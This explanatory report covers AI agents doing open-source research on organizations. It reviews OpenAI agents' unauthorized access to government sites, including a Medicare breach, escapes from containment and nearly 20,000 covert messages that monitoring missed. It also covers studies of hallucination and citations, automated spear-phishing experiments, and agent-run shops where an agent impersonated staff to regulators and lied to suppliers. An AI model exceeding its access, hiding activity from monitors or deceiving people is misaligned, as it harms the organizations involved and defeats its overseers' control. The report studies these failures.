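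Cable and colleagues found no instance in their two datasets of agents obtaining non-public information, but that finding doesn't extend beyond those datasets. Asymmetric says that *most* of the data its agents collected was public, and that public evidence alone can't show whether the agents reached anything sensitive. Smalley reports that, in a separate case, OpenAI's agents obtained non-public information from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

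### How sure is the link to OpenAI?

Outsiders can see some of the agents' requests but not their instructions, reasoning or final answers. They therefore can't tell how many of the agents on the Education Department's website got the question right, or whether a particular run was training, a test or something else.

More than 10,000 of the requests to that website, about 5 percent of the total, carried a label beginning with "oai", presumably short for OpenAI. The sender adds the label, so anyone could have written it, and it points at most to a company, not a particular model. Cable and colleagues note that 99.6 percent of the labeled requests specified a year, a measure and a state, as the benchmark question requires, but many other questions about state totals would require the same. The traffic also contains the exact codes for race-based bullying and the four states, which are stronger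 evidence of a match with the benchmark question.

There is less evidence for Asymmetric's count. The company published only days after it began investigating and gave little detail on how it reached its conclusions. Smalley wrote on October 1 that no outside expert had confirmed them. Asymmetric also sells investigations of this kind, so it benefits from the attention.

The count of 55 can't show how agents usually behave either. Investigators found these agents because their requests left public records, which ordinary browsing does not. OpenAI's agents may well have done ordinary research on thousands of other websites without anyone noticing or having reason to object.

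### OpenAI's account

OpenAI confirmed part of this activity on September 25. Its models had used public information on two SEC websites and data from the Census Bureau, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). The company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to the SEC's data. It said most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, in which agents went to government websites because these are authoritative. It was still reviewing Transluce's findings.

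This account is believable and fits the benchmark question well, but it comes from the company with the most to lose, and only that company can see what the agents were told to do. "Routine research" describes the task, not how the agents carried it out. An agent can research an ordinary question about schools in ways that the website's owner never agreed to.

Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by September 26, four of them Australian government bodies. OpenAI says a notification doesn't necessarily mean there was a security incident, since it may only point out a weakness the organization might want to fix. The number therefore can't be read as a count of break-ins or compared directly with Asymmetric's 55 websites.

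OpenAI also accepted some blame for how it had set up the agents. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), it said some models had used the internet in unintended ways and others had lacked the ideal restrictions. It has since added measures to prevent such incidents or catch them earlier.

### The official response

The Education Department told Huamani and Burke that it had found no evidence of impact on its website or databases. In the Australian government's more serious case, OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in mid-August but did not make it public. It apologized on September 28, after the prime minister had told reporters about it.

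American officials had started asking questions before the activity on government websites came to light, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. On August 4, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI to preserve all records of that attack and said the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. On September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization, and a list of the websites they had used to get around their restrictions. It also asked why METR and Redwood, two AI safety organizations that had audited the agents' activity, had received data for only a limited period. Both letters are requests for information, so they don't establish what the agents did or whether it was illegal.

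The senator also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. Monitoring an agent's searches is a safeguard only if somebody or something reads the records soon enough to intervene. OpenAI is now reviewing roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), and has said this could take months. Transluce told the Education Department on September 25 about the requests the agents had made on June 17, 100 days earlier.

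## Where are the results wrong or incomplete?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the agents on the Education Department's website answered the question about school counselors correctly. Similarly, many papers on AI and open-source intelligence describe what a system can do, but few measure how often it is wrong.

### One measurement in 74 studies

In July 2026, Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, most of them on language models in OSINT and cybersecurity. More than twenty cite hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, as a concern, but only one, by Allam, measured it in the finished output of an OSINT system. That system ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and retrieved facts from a document collection Allam built for it. Its hallucination rate was 4 percent, and it failed to complete 11 percent of its tasks.

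Palmieri and colleagues treat the 4 percent as a minimum, because an agent on the open web works with unvetted pages. Nobody else can repeat the test, since Allam's data are private. The survey also found no benchmark that research groups share. Each group tests its own system in its own way, so their results can't be compared.

Palmieri and colleagues' survey covers 74 papers, but 14 of them concern unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery, and they fully analyzed only 48. One of the 48 describes the lead author's own agent, which the survey calls the most comprehensive design it reviewed. They started from a collection of papers they had already sorted by theme, and they say that someone repeating the search might end up with a different set. The search terms came from intelligence work and cybersecurity, so the survey probably missed research like the studies of ministers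 and supply chains, which did count errors. The survey is good evidence that people who build OSINT systems rarely measure hallucination, but it doesn't show that nobody does.

### Why multiple-choice tests suggested more

Palmieri and colleagues also describe CyberMetric, a test of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91 percent of them correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72 percent. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) tested the same model on the work that such experts do. Most of the team was at Microsoft. The tasks came from the daily routine of a corporate threat intelligence group, whose analysts decide which articles deserve attention, search for more on each incident, and draft a report.

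| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the relevant articles: precision / recall | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.40 / 0.91 |
| Extract traces of an attack, such as file fingerprints: precision | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Name the attackers' techniques: precision / recall | 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.18 |
| Explain how the attack happened: accuracy out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Describe the attacking group: accuracy out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 |

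In the first task, GPT-4o's scores are consistent with 99 of the 488 articles being relevant. On that count, the model kept 98 relevant articles and 175 irrelevant ones, so an analyst would still have had to read 273. On techniques, its precision and recall give an F1 of only 0.25.

Multiple-choice questions are easier partly because a model only has to recognize the right answer, and with four options a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The questions also cover settled knowledge, which a model is likely to have seen in training, and there are no irrelevant articles to discard. A news article about a new attack, by contrast, may describe what the attackers did without naming the techniques or giving their number, so a model can miss some and wrongly add others.

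Of these tasks, describing the attacking group is the closest to researching an organization, and GPT-4o got its lowest accuracy rating on it. But o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, more than doubled that rating, and the best models of late 2026 would surely do better, so the scores are out of date. The finding that the same model can beat experts on a quiz and do poorly at their job is more durable.

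### Invented facts

Models make up facts most often when they answer from memory. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a July test in which models without tools answered 2,925 questions, each about two named scientists. Error rates ranged from 2.5 percent for Gemini to 37 percent for DeepSeek without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, DeepSeek's rate fell to 11 percent. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4 percent. An agent that has opened the right page should therefore rarely make up information that the page provides.

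An AI agent may still infer too much from what it reads. In *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues gave eight chatbots a file on a fictional group, with social media posts, a news article and its website's registration record. Many of the chatbots inferred that the group might be in Iceland, because its web address was registered through a company based there. That is weak evidence, since people can register an address through a company in another country. All the chatbots conceded that the inference might be wrong, but only after the researchers asked about possible mistakes.

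The researchers then asked for a summary presenting the group as a credible and imminent threat. Five of the eight chatbots complied, according to the results table, although all eight had earlier rejected the suggestion that the group was extremist. The study was small, used coarse ratings and tested older models. It still shows that a chatbot can assess a group soundly and then write a misleading report about it if the user wants a particular conclusion.

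### Merged namesakes

Results can combine information about different people who share a name. *mimeo* (2026), which describes a program that compiles the public work of well-known experts, gives the example of an economist and a basketball coach. The program runs one search and uses a language model to judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, and nobody is there to choose the right person, the program stops.

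Models can match records well when the records are good. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), GPT-5 Nano, a small model, reached an F1 of 0.95 at deciding whether two records referred to the same entity. Its instructions were to match two records unless they contradicted each other, and not to count a missing field as a difference. This rule works if most records contain birth dates or company numbers. It would wrongly match the stray job advert from "Tolvane" to the furniture maker, because the advert has no address and so contradicts nothing in the furniture maker's profile.

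One wrong match can also lead to others. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (November 2026) tested language models on French suppliers in European procurement records and found that models accept new records more easily as a profile grows. For each of 266 suppliers with many records, a model started with a profile of up to 16 verified records and could add another true record or one of two lookalikes from other legal entities. In 61 of the 266 cases, the first lookalike had the same displayed name as a record in the profile. An agent that researches a company builds a profile in much the same way. If it wrongly adds the shopfitter's advert to Tolvane's profile, the shopfitter's insolvency will seem to fit better.

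Models also attach real names to the wrong people. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared how a model and research assistants named the speakers in transcripts of public meetings. When their answers didn't match, the name the model gave appeared elsewhere in the transcript 86 percent of the time. Checking that the named person exists would not catch this mistake.

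### Stale facts

There is little evidence on how often agents report outdated facts, because most benchmarks fix the dates in their questions. *DRBENCHER* (2026) has some data on the problem in a benchmark's answer key, but not in agents' answers. Two annotators disagreed on 38 of 159 items, and out-of-date reference data caused four of those disagreements, or 2.5 percent of the items.

The risk that a fact is out of date depends mostly on the kind of fact. A company's founding year doesn't change, while tax records suggest that about 55 percent of supply links change from one year to the next. If that means 55 percent of them end, a supply map that was perfect when it was made would have a precision of 0.45 a year later. Outdated facts are also hard to catch because the cited page supports them, so a user has to check the page's date as well as its content.

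### Citations that do not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in reports by 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked, and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 77 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent.

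When models searched more, the pages they cited supported a smaller share of their claims. When GPT-5.4 could make two tool calls, such as a search or opening a page, the cited pages supported 79 percent of its claims. With ten calls the share was 46 percent, and with 150 it was 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell less steeply, from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues think that the models mix up facts from different sources as the amount of text grows. Zhu and colleagues found that models missed more facts in longer texts, which is consistent with this explanation.

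These figures probably overstate the problem. A language model graded the claims and failed any it was unsure about. The program that paired claims with citations also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Some of those sentences may be the agent's own analysis, which no page would support, and long reports probably contain more of them.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests with quite different results. In DeepResearch Bench, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. In DRACO, which uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The strictness of the grader evidently matters a lot. In all these tests, though,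 a working link to a relevant page was weak evidence for a claim.

### Omissions

Agents missed far more of ministers' posts than they invented, and the maps of chip suppliers probably lack most of the real links. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, show how much an agent can leave out without any sign of it in the report. In April 2026, they gave Google's research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times. Each report named about 162 organizations, products, techniques and other entities. The researchers then divided the number of names that two reports had in common by the number that appeared in either. The median result was 0.12. For two reports of 162 names, that is

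$$\frac{0.12}{1.12} \times (162 + 162) \approx 35$$

names in common, or about a fifth of each report. The overlap in sources was even smaller. Each report cited about 79 pages, and two reports typically shared only one or two of them.

New names kept appearing at an almost constant rate up to the tenth report, except for countries and known hacker groups, which are relatively few. So an agent may cover the main players in a field consistently but vary in which others it includes.

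Not all of these differences are omissions, since an open-ended question has no fixed list of answers and two different selections can both be good. The study also covers only one question and one system. Language models extracted the names and merged the variants, and nobody audited that step, so some of the apparent differences may be variants of the same name that the models failed to match. Still, anyone who treats one such report as a complete list is probably mistaken, and running the agent again is an easy way to check.

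### Planted and copied falsehoods

An agent can copy a source perfectly and still be wrong if the source is false. In one experiment that Palmieri and colleagues review, Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to write fake reports on cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters judged the fakes genuine about as often as the real reports. An automated system that processed the fakes added their false claims to its database of hacker groups and attacks. Ten people is a small sample, but models in 2026 are much stronger than GPT-2 and would write better fakes.

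Falsehoods are common even without such an attack. In another study from the survey, Niu and colleagues examined 1.96 million tweets from 48 OSINT communities and found that 9 percent contained misinformation. Palmieri and colleagues point out that the agents they reviewed had been tested only on material the testers assumed to be genuine.

False information in a company profile is more likely to come from the company itself than from forgers. The company may exaggerate its size or its list of customers. Trade directories and news sites then copy the claim, so five websites may all be repeating one source.

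### How errors add up

Small error rates matter more when someone needs the whole profile to be right. If each of 40 facts has an independent 0.90 chance of being correct, which was the precision of the Tolvane profile, the chance that all of them are correct is

$$0.90^{40} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percent. Chains suffer in the same way. At 0.884, the precision that annotators measured for relationships on chip firms' web pages, a chain of three supply links is wholly correct 69 percent of the time ($0.884^3$).

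The errors are not independent. Three of the four mistakes in the Tolvane profile came from a single job advert. If the 40 facts came from ten sources, four from each, and each source were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of a flawless profile would rise to 35 percent ($0.90^{10}$) at the same precision of 0.90, but any flawed profile would contain at least four errors.

Agents can also cross-check. Suppose that an agent looks up every fact in a second source, which is also right 90 percent of the time, and keeps only the facts on which the two agree. If two wrong sources give the same false answer one time in ten, the precision of what remains is

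$$\frac{0.90^2}{0.90^2 + 0.10^2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.999$$

To get this gain, the agent has to drop about 19 percent of the facts, nearly half of which are true. The gain also depends on the second source being independent of the first.

| Assumption | Chance that all 40 facts are correct |
|---|---|
| Each fact is independently right 90% of the time | 1.5% |
| Ten sources of four facts each, entirely right or entirely wrong | 35% |
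| An independent second source confirms every fact | 95% |
| The same, but 30% of the second sources copied the first | 24% |

Cross-checking therefore answers most of the objection that errors compound, provided that the agent can tell an independent source from a copy of the first. In practice, checks have helped less. When Chen and colleagues compared the models' output with outside databases, the precision of the extracted traces rose by 2 to 5 percentage points, according to their results table (they give the gain as 26 points in the text). For attack techniques, precision rose by 1 to 7 points, while recall fell slightly.

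### What no search can find

Each of the 100 tasks in *DRBench* requires both public facts from the web and internal facts from a company's emails, chats and files. In one task, an employee of Lee's Market, a fictional American supermarket chain, asks how the company can use new food traceability rules to improve safety and win customers' trust. The public facts are that grocers must record lot codes for high-risk foods, that these records help them sell food before it expires, and that some regional chains expect the rules to increase trust. The internal facts are that Lee's Market tracks 250 high-risk products, that it recently cut food waste by 8 percent, and that 85 percent of its high-risk suppliers already comply.

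A perfect web search would find only the first three facts, which describe the rules and the industry. Everything about Lee's Market itself is in its files. The test exaggerates how little is on the web, because Lee's Market is fictional and nobody publishes anything about it.

In the test, the agent found 60 percent of the internal facts with GPT-5, the best model, but none of the public ones with any of the nine models. The question named the regulation, but the agents searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices". Apparently they didn't detect that the company's files lacked the text of the rules. The scoring may partly explain why they found no public facts, since those for each task came from one page that the researchers had chosen in advance. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer agents would probably do better.

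In *Don't Stop Early* (2026), Choubey, Huang and colleagues at Salesforce, a business software company, ran a similar comparison with real companies. Their system prepares sales staff for meetings with customers. Its reports cover a customer's organizational structure, goals, problems and current suppliers' competitors, which is close to what the timber merchant wants to know about Tolvane. They tested the system on ten customers, using GPT-4.1. Graders rated 72 percent of its answers as highly actionable when it used only web search, and 82 percent when it also had access to Salesforce's internal records.

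Public sources supplied most of the information that looked useful, but the study did not test whether the answers were true. The extra records were the seller's own, such as notes on earlier deals, so neither version of the system had access to the customer's internal information.

Companies keep some of what an outsider would want to know in private documents. Tolvane has no reason to announce who supplies its glue, and most data center operators don't reveal whether a site runs AI. Tolvane's purchasing rules, such as the sum above which a second director has to approve an order, probably exist only in an internal memo. Public bodies are more open about procedure, because many have to publish their tender rules and answer freedom-of-information requests, but what officials do may differ from the written procedure.

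Other knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but have never written it down. A foreman at Tolvane may know which grade of oak tends to warp, or that the purchasing manager ignores offers that arrive in December. A person could learn this by working there or asking, but even a very capable agent limited to open sources could only guess at it from how similar firms operate.

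## Do the results work when someone acts on them?

For the timber merchant, the real test of a profile of Tolvane is whether it helps to win the order.

Evidence on how well such research works in practice comes mainly from two sources. Security researchers have had AI systems research people and write to them, then counted how many clicked a link. A start-up has put agents in charge of small shops, where they have to deal with real suppliers and public authorities.

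### Research on 101 volunteers

Phishing messages are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient, so its success depends partly on research. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test on people of the whole process, from the web search to the click. An agent running on GPT-4o researched each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the message. The 101 participants, recruited mostly through universities, had signed up for a study of targeted marketing emails and didn't know that anyone was counting clicks.

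The researchers judged 88 percent of the profiles to be accurate and sufficient. Another 8 percent described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 percent described somebody else. Participants had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made it easy to tell them apart from other people with the same name. An agent that started with only a name would probably pick the wrong person more often.

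Heiding and colleagues also did the job by hand for four people. They spent about 23 minutes researching each person and 10 minutes writing the message. The automated version took no human time and cost about four cents.

Of the people who got an ordinary phishing message, 12 percent clicked. The rate was 54 percent for messages by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated messages, and 56 percent when a person could correct the AI's work. Each group had about 25 people, so a rate of 54 percent has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The gap between 12 and 54 percent is too large to be chance, but the experiment couldn't have detected a moderate difference between the human experts and the AI.

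The tie is also less impressive because the experts sent everyone in their group the same message, which relied only on the recipients being students or researchers. That message did as well as 25 messages based on individual research. The automated profiles were therefore good enough to act on, but most of their detail may have been unnecessary.

### From a university's name to its staff

The studies of ministers gave agents the names of the people to research, but Kim, Song and colleagues, in *When LLMs Go Online*, gave them only the name of a university. In mid-2024, their agents had to list the computer science professors at ten leading universities and find each professor's contact details. The GPT-4o agent correctly named 570 professors and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent 612. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task.

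| Detail | GPT-4o: share of its professors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: share of its professors |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 95% |
| Office address | 91% | 89% |
| Personal web page | 78% | 92% |
| Phone number | 71% | 62% |

These rates are generous because the agents tried five times for each professor, and one correct answer counted as a success. If the attempts had been independent, a 22 percent chance of finding the phone number each time would have given a 71 percent success rate ($1 - 0.78^5$). Someone who wanted to call a professor would still have had to work out which answer was right.

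An agent that saw only search snippets did worse on phone numbers and offices than one that opened the pages, because one snippet often mixes the details of several professors. Without web access, Claude produced 1,384 names, of which 795 were correct.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether such research makes a message more convincing. They showed 60 volunteers personalized messages, each written starting from only the volunteer's email address, and asked what they would do. With web search, 27 percent said they would click on the link in Claude's general-purpose message, compared with 22 percent without it, a difference of three people. For GPT-4o, search doubled the rate from 10 to 20 percent, or from six people to 12. Other kinds of message had higher rates, up to 47 percent.

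The volunteers' jobs affected how much the research helped. For any type of message, at most 12 percent of the academics said none of the information matched them. Among people who worked outside universities, the figure reached 41 percent even when the system had searched the web. Most other employers publish less about their staff than universities, which usually have staff pages.

### What 7,741 employees clicked on

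The largest test since then took place at a German university, as part of its regular security training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent messages to 7,741 employees and counted their clicks. Their extraction pipeline condensed a few search results into a profile and wrote a message from it. It ran on small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and cost about 3 cents per person.

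Only 52 percent of the employees had public information linked to their email address, so the rest got a generic message. Of those who got a personalized message, 10 percent clicked, compared with about 4 percent of those who got a generic one.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate. But there was no public information about most of the people who got a generic message, and these people may handle email differently from the others. A few hundred people with public information also got a generic message, and comparing them with those who got a personalized one is fairer.

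| Public information about the recipient | Personalized message | Generic message by a language model | Generic message by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, the generic messages had average click rates of roughly 7 and 5 percent, so personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. This estimate is also rough, because the generic figures in the top three rows come from about 100 people each.

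The people with the most public information were the hardest to fool, and researching them added almost nothing. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, so the messages contained fewer specifics. But the differences in wording they measured are small and may not explain why the click rate fell by half. People with long public records may get more unsolicited mail and trust it less. Longer profiles may also contain more mistakes, which counting shared words can't detect.

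A researcher with phishing expertise also wrote to 100 employees, spending five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each. Of those who received the message, 24 percent clicked. The researcher used the same kind of web pages as the models, so the advantage came from choosing and using the facts well. A frontier model from late 2026 might close much of this gap, since the models tested were small and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a side trial. In Heiding's experiment, a stronger model also matched the experts.

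The university had warned its staff that test messages were coming, which probably lowered the click rate. It had also set its spam filter to let them through, which could have raised it, although in a separate check the filter caught only one of 3,949 messages.

In an earlier field study at a large university, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), 87 of 684 recipients clicked on messages that a language model had written, and 35 went on to enter data. The click rate depended heavily on the topic. One of 216 people clicked when the topic was common, compared with 40 of 227 when it was timely. Knowing about an organization's current events may help an attacker more than a long list of facts about its staff.

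### When a detail hurts

The experiments with real clicks can't show which facts made the difference. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in September, instead asked 180 American workers to rate simulated messages that GPT-4o had written for them. The participants supplied the details themselves, so the survey tested the effect of correct information, not whether an agent could find it. The messages had four levels of detail, the lowest using only the employer's name. Higher levels added the person's name and job title, then their duties, and finally a colleague and a shared project.

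Average credibility rose from 57 out of 100 at the lowest level to 64 at the highest, and the share of people who said they would open the link rose from 32 to 43 percent. Most of the increase in that share came with the step to the highest level. People who would not have opened the link were less likely to say they would report the most detailed messages and more likely to say they would just delete them.

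When participants explained their ratings, 220 of their 329 comments on personal details gave those details as a reason to believe the message, and 109 gave them as a reason to doubt it. One participant received a request about lesson plans but doesn't write any. Another noticed that a message came from an events team their employer doesn't have. A message could fail even when every fact the participant had supplied was right, because the model had guessed the other details about the workplace.

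This is why precision matters more than the number of facts. Suppose someone writes to an organization and mentions four facts from a profile. If each fact has an independent 0.81 chance of being correct, which was the system's precision in the San Diego study, all four will be correct only 43 percent of the time ($0.81^4$). At the human analyst's precision of 0.95, all four would be correct 81 percent of the time. A writer with the weaker profile should therefore use only the fact they are surest of. If a merchant's letter complimented Tolvane on its shopfitting, the purchasing manager would see at once that the merchant had the wrong firm.

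Errors matter less in mass mailings than when someone needs one particular organization to agree. Czybik's pipeline sometimes merged information about people with similar names, and 330 people still clicked.

The survey measured what people said they would do, which isn't the same as what they do.

| Study | What counted | Least tailored message | Most tailored AI message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicks by 101 volunteers | 12% | 54% |
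| Kim and colleagues, Claude | Stated intention of 60 volunteers | 22% | 27% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Clicks by 7,741 employees | About 4% | 10% |
| Francia and colleagues | Stated intention of 180 workers | 32% | 43% |

For the least tailored messages, Francia's survey found a rate of 32 percent, while Czybik's was 4 percent. The people and messages differed, so one rate can't be converted into the other, but the gap is a good reason not to read the survey as a forecast. Francia's participants knew that the messages were fake and that the links did nothing, and they had to choose an action for every message. In a real inbox, they might have ignored a message or clicked without thinking. Francia and colleagues therefore use their results only to compare levels of detail.

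### Agents that run shops

An agent that runs a shop has to find suppliers, open accounts and satisfy the authorities, and the people it deals with usually have no reason to distrust it. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that the agent searched the web effectively for suppliers of unusual products, and quickly found two for a Dutch specialty, but made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. According to The Decoder, it lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

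The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and gave the agent more tools, including customer-tracking software. According to Anthropic, weeks with a loss largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent could still be manipulated. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* describes how Wall Street Journal reporters got an agent to give away its entire stock. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better with the office machine. He has an interest in saying so, and the AI researchers in that office are unusually friendly customers.

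The agent in this project lost money on pricing and on customers who wanted a bargain, not because of poor research. It could find suppliers from the start.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It found painters on the review site Yelp, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote after 13 days, reports deals to sell local artists' work on commission, but also vendors who stopped answering.

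Luna did less well at running the shop. It made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large orders that nobody needed. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Luna dismissed a worker for lateness in August, it had forgotten the policy it had written. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was "losing money fast".

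### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' third business is the clearest example of an agent dealing with institutions. In mid-April 2026, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, took over a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. It was told to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself. People make the coffee, and Mona sends them instructions through a messaging app.

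| What Mona had to do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Get electricity and internet | Arranged contracts for both |
| Get a permit to handle food | Obtained |
| Get a permit for outdoor seating | Obtained, after the police sent back the first application |
| Find suppliers | Opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries |
| Order the right amount of bread | Ordered too much on some days and too late on others |
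| Attract customers | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days by November |

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes the permits and contracts, and Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) describes the bread. Mona had no inside knowledge of Swedish permit offices at the start but still completed several procedures that many newcomers find tedious.

Mona also made things up. Willison quotes Andon Labs' report that the first application for outdoor seating included Mona's sketch of a street it had never seen. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that two weeks after the opening, Mona had also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. In an earlier vending simulation, a Claude agent sought an advantage by lying to suppliers about what their competitors charged.

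The café earned about $4,700 in its first two weeks, when it was a novelty. By Landymore's report of May 12, sales had reached only $5,700, while Mona had spent more than $16,000. Some of that was setup cost, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Andon Labs blames the agent's limited memory, since earlier orders drop out of the text Mona can read at one time. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café still made no profit in November, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded sales.

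Some of the problems affected outsiders. When Mona makes a mistake with an order, it often sends its suppliers several emails marked as emergencies. Willison objects that suppliers and police officers never agreed to take part in the experiment.

### Is a good profile enough?

A profile may help a lot in these tasks because institutions publish what outsiders need to deal with them. A permit office wants applications, a wholesaler wants customers, and a university wants people to find its professors, so they provide forms, price lists and staff pages. The forms also show what else the office needs to know. Mona had to find the right online service and answer the questions, but it didn't have to understand how the Stockholm police reach decisions.

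Such procedures also correct mistakes. The police rejected the invented sketch, but Mona tried again and got the permit. An agent can therefore succeed with a flawed profile if the institution points out the errors and allows another attempt. The Education Department's website similarly let OpenAI's agents guess its codes.

The opposing reading is that success depends on access, trust and practice, which an agent can't get from a profile. Mona could apply for outdoor seating because the police service didn't require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals. An agent that knows everything about a procedure still can't complete it without an identity the office accepts. Andon Labs had also signed the lease and provided the money, so the wholesalers were dealing with a company that could pay. Luna depended on vendors who could stop replying.

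The phishing experiments provide some of the best evidence that practical experience matters. An experienced person working from similar web pages got more than twice as many clicks as a pipeline of small models. In Francia's survey, 58 of the 62 comments about the communication channel were negative. Participants noticed that a real request would have come by phone or through their office's messaging app. Workplace habits like these rarely appear in public sources, and nobody had included them in the profiles.

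Neither obstacle is permanent. An agent's owner can lend it an identity, a bank account and a reputation, as Andon Labs did. Agents can also get better in practice. The office shop went from losing money to making it within about a year, but better models and better tools arrived together, so their effects can't be separated.

The shops' losses are weaker evidence for the second reading than they seem. Many cafés run by people also lose money, and Andon Labs didn't give a human newcomer the same premises and budget for comparison. Much of what went wrong was forgotten orders and a lack of customers, which a better profile of the suppliers or the permit office would not have fixed. The permit applications are more informative, because the agent needed to know how an institution works and it got the permits it asked for.

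The disagreement comes down to whether the other side has to choose you and whether you get a second try. A permit office has to process any complete application and returns incomplete ones, while a purchasing manager can ignore an offer without saying why. For a few cents, an agent could probably find the right address at Tolvane and send a competent offer. Whether the offer wins the order depends on the price of the wood, how satisfied Tolvane is with its current supplier, and whether the purchasing manager trusts a stranger to deliver.
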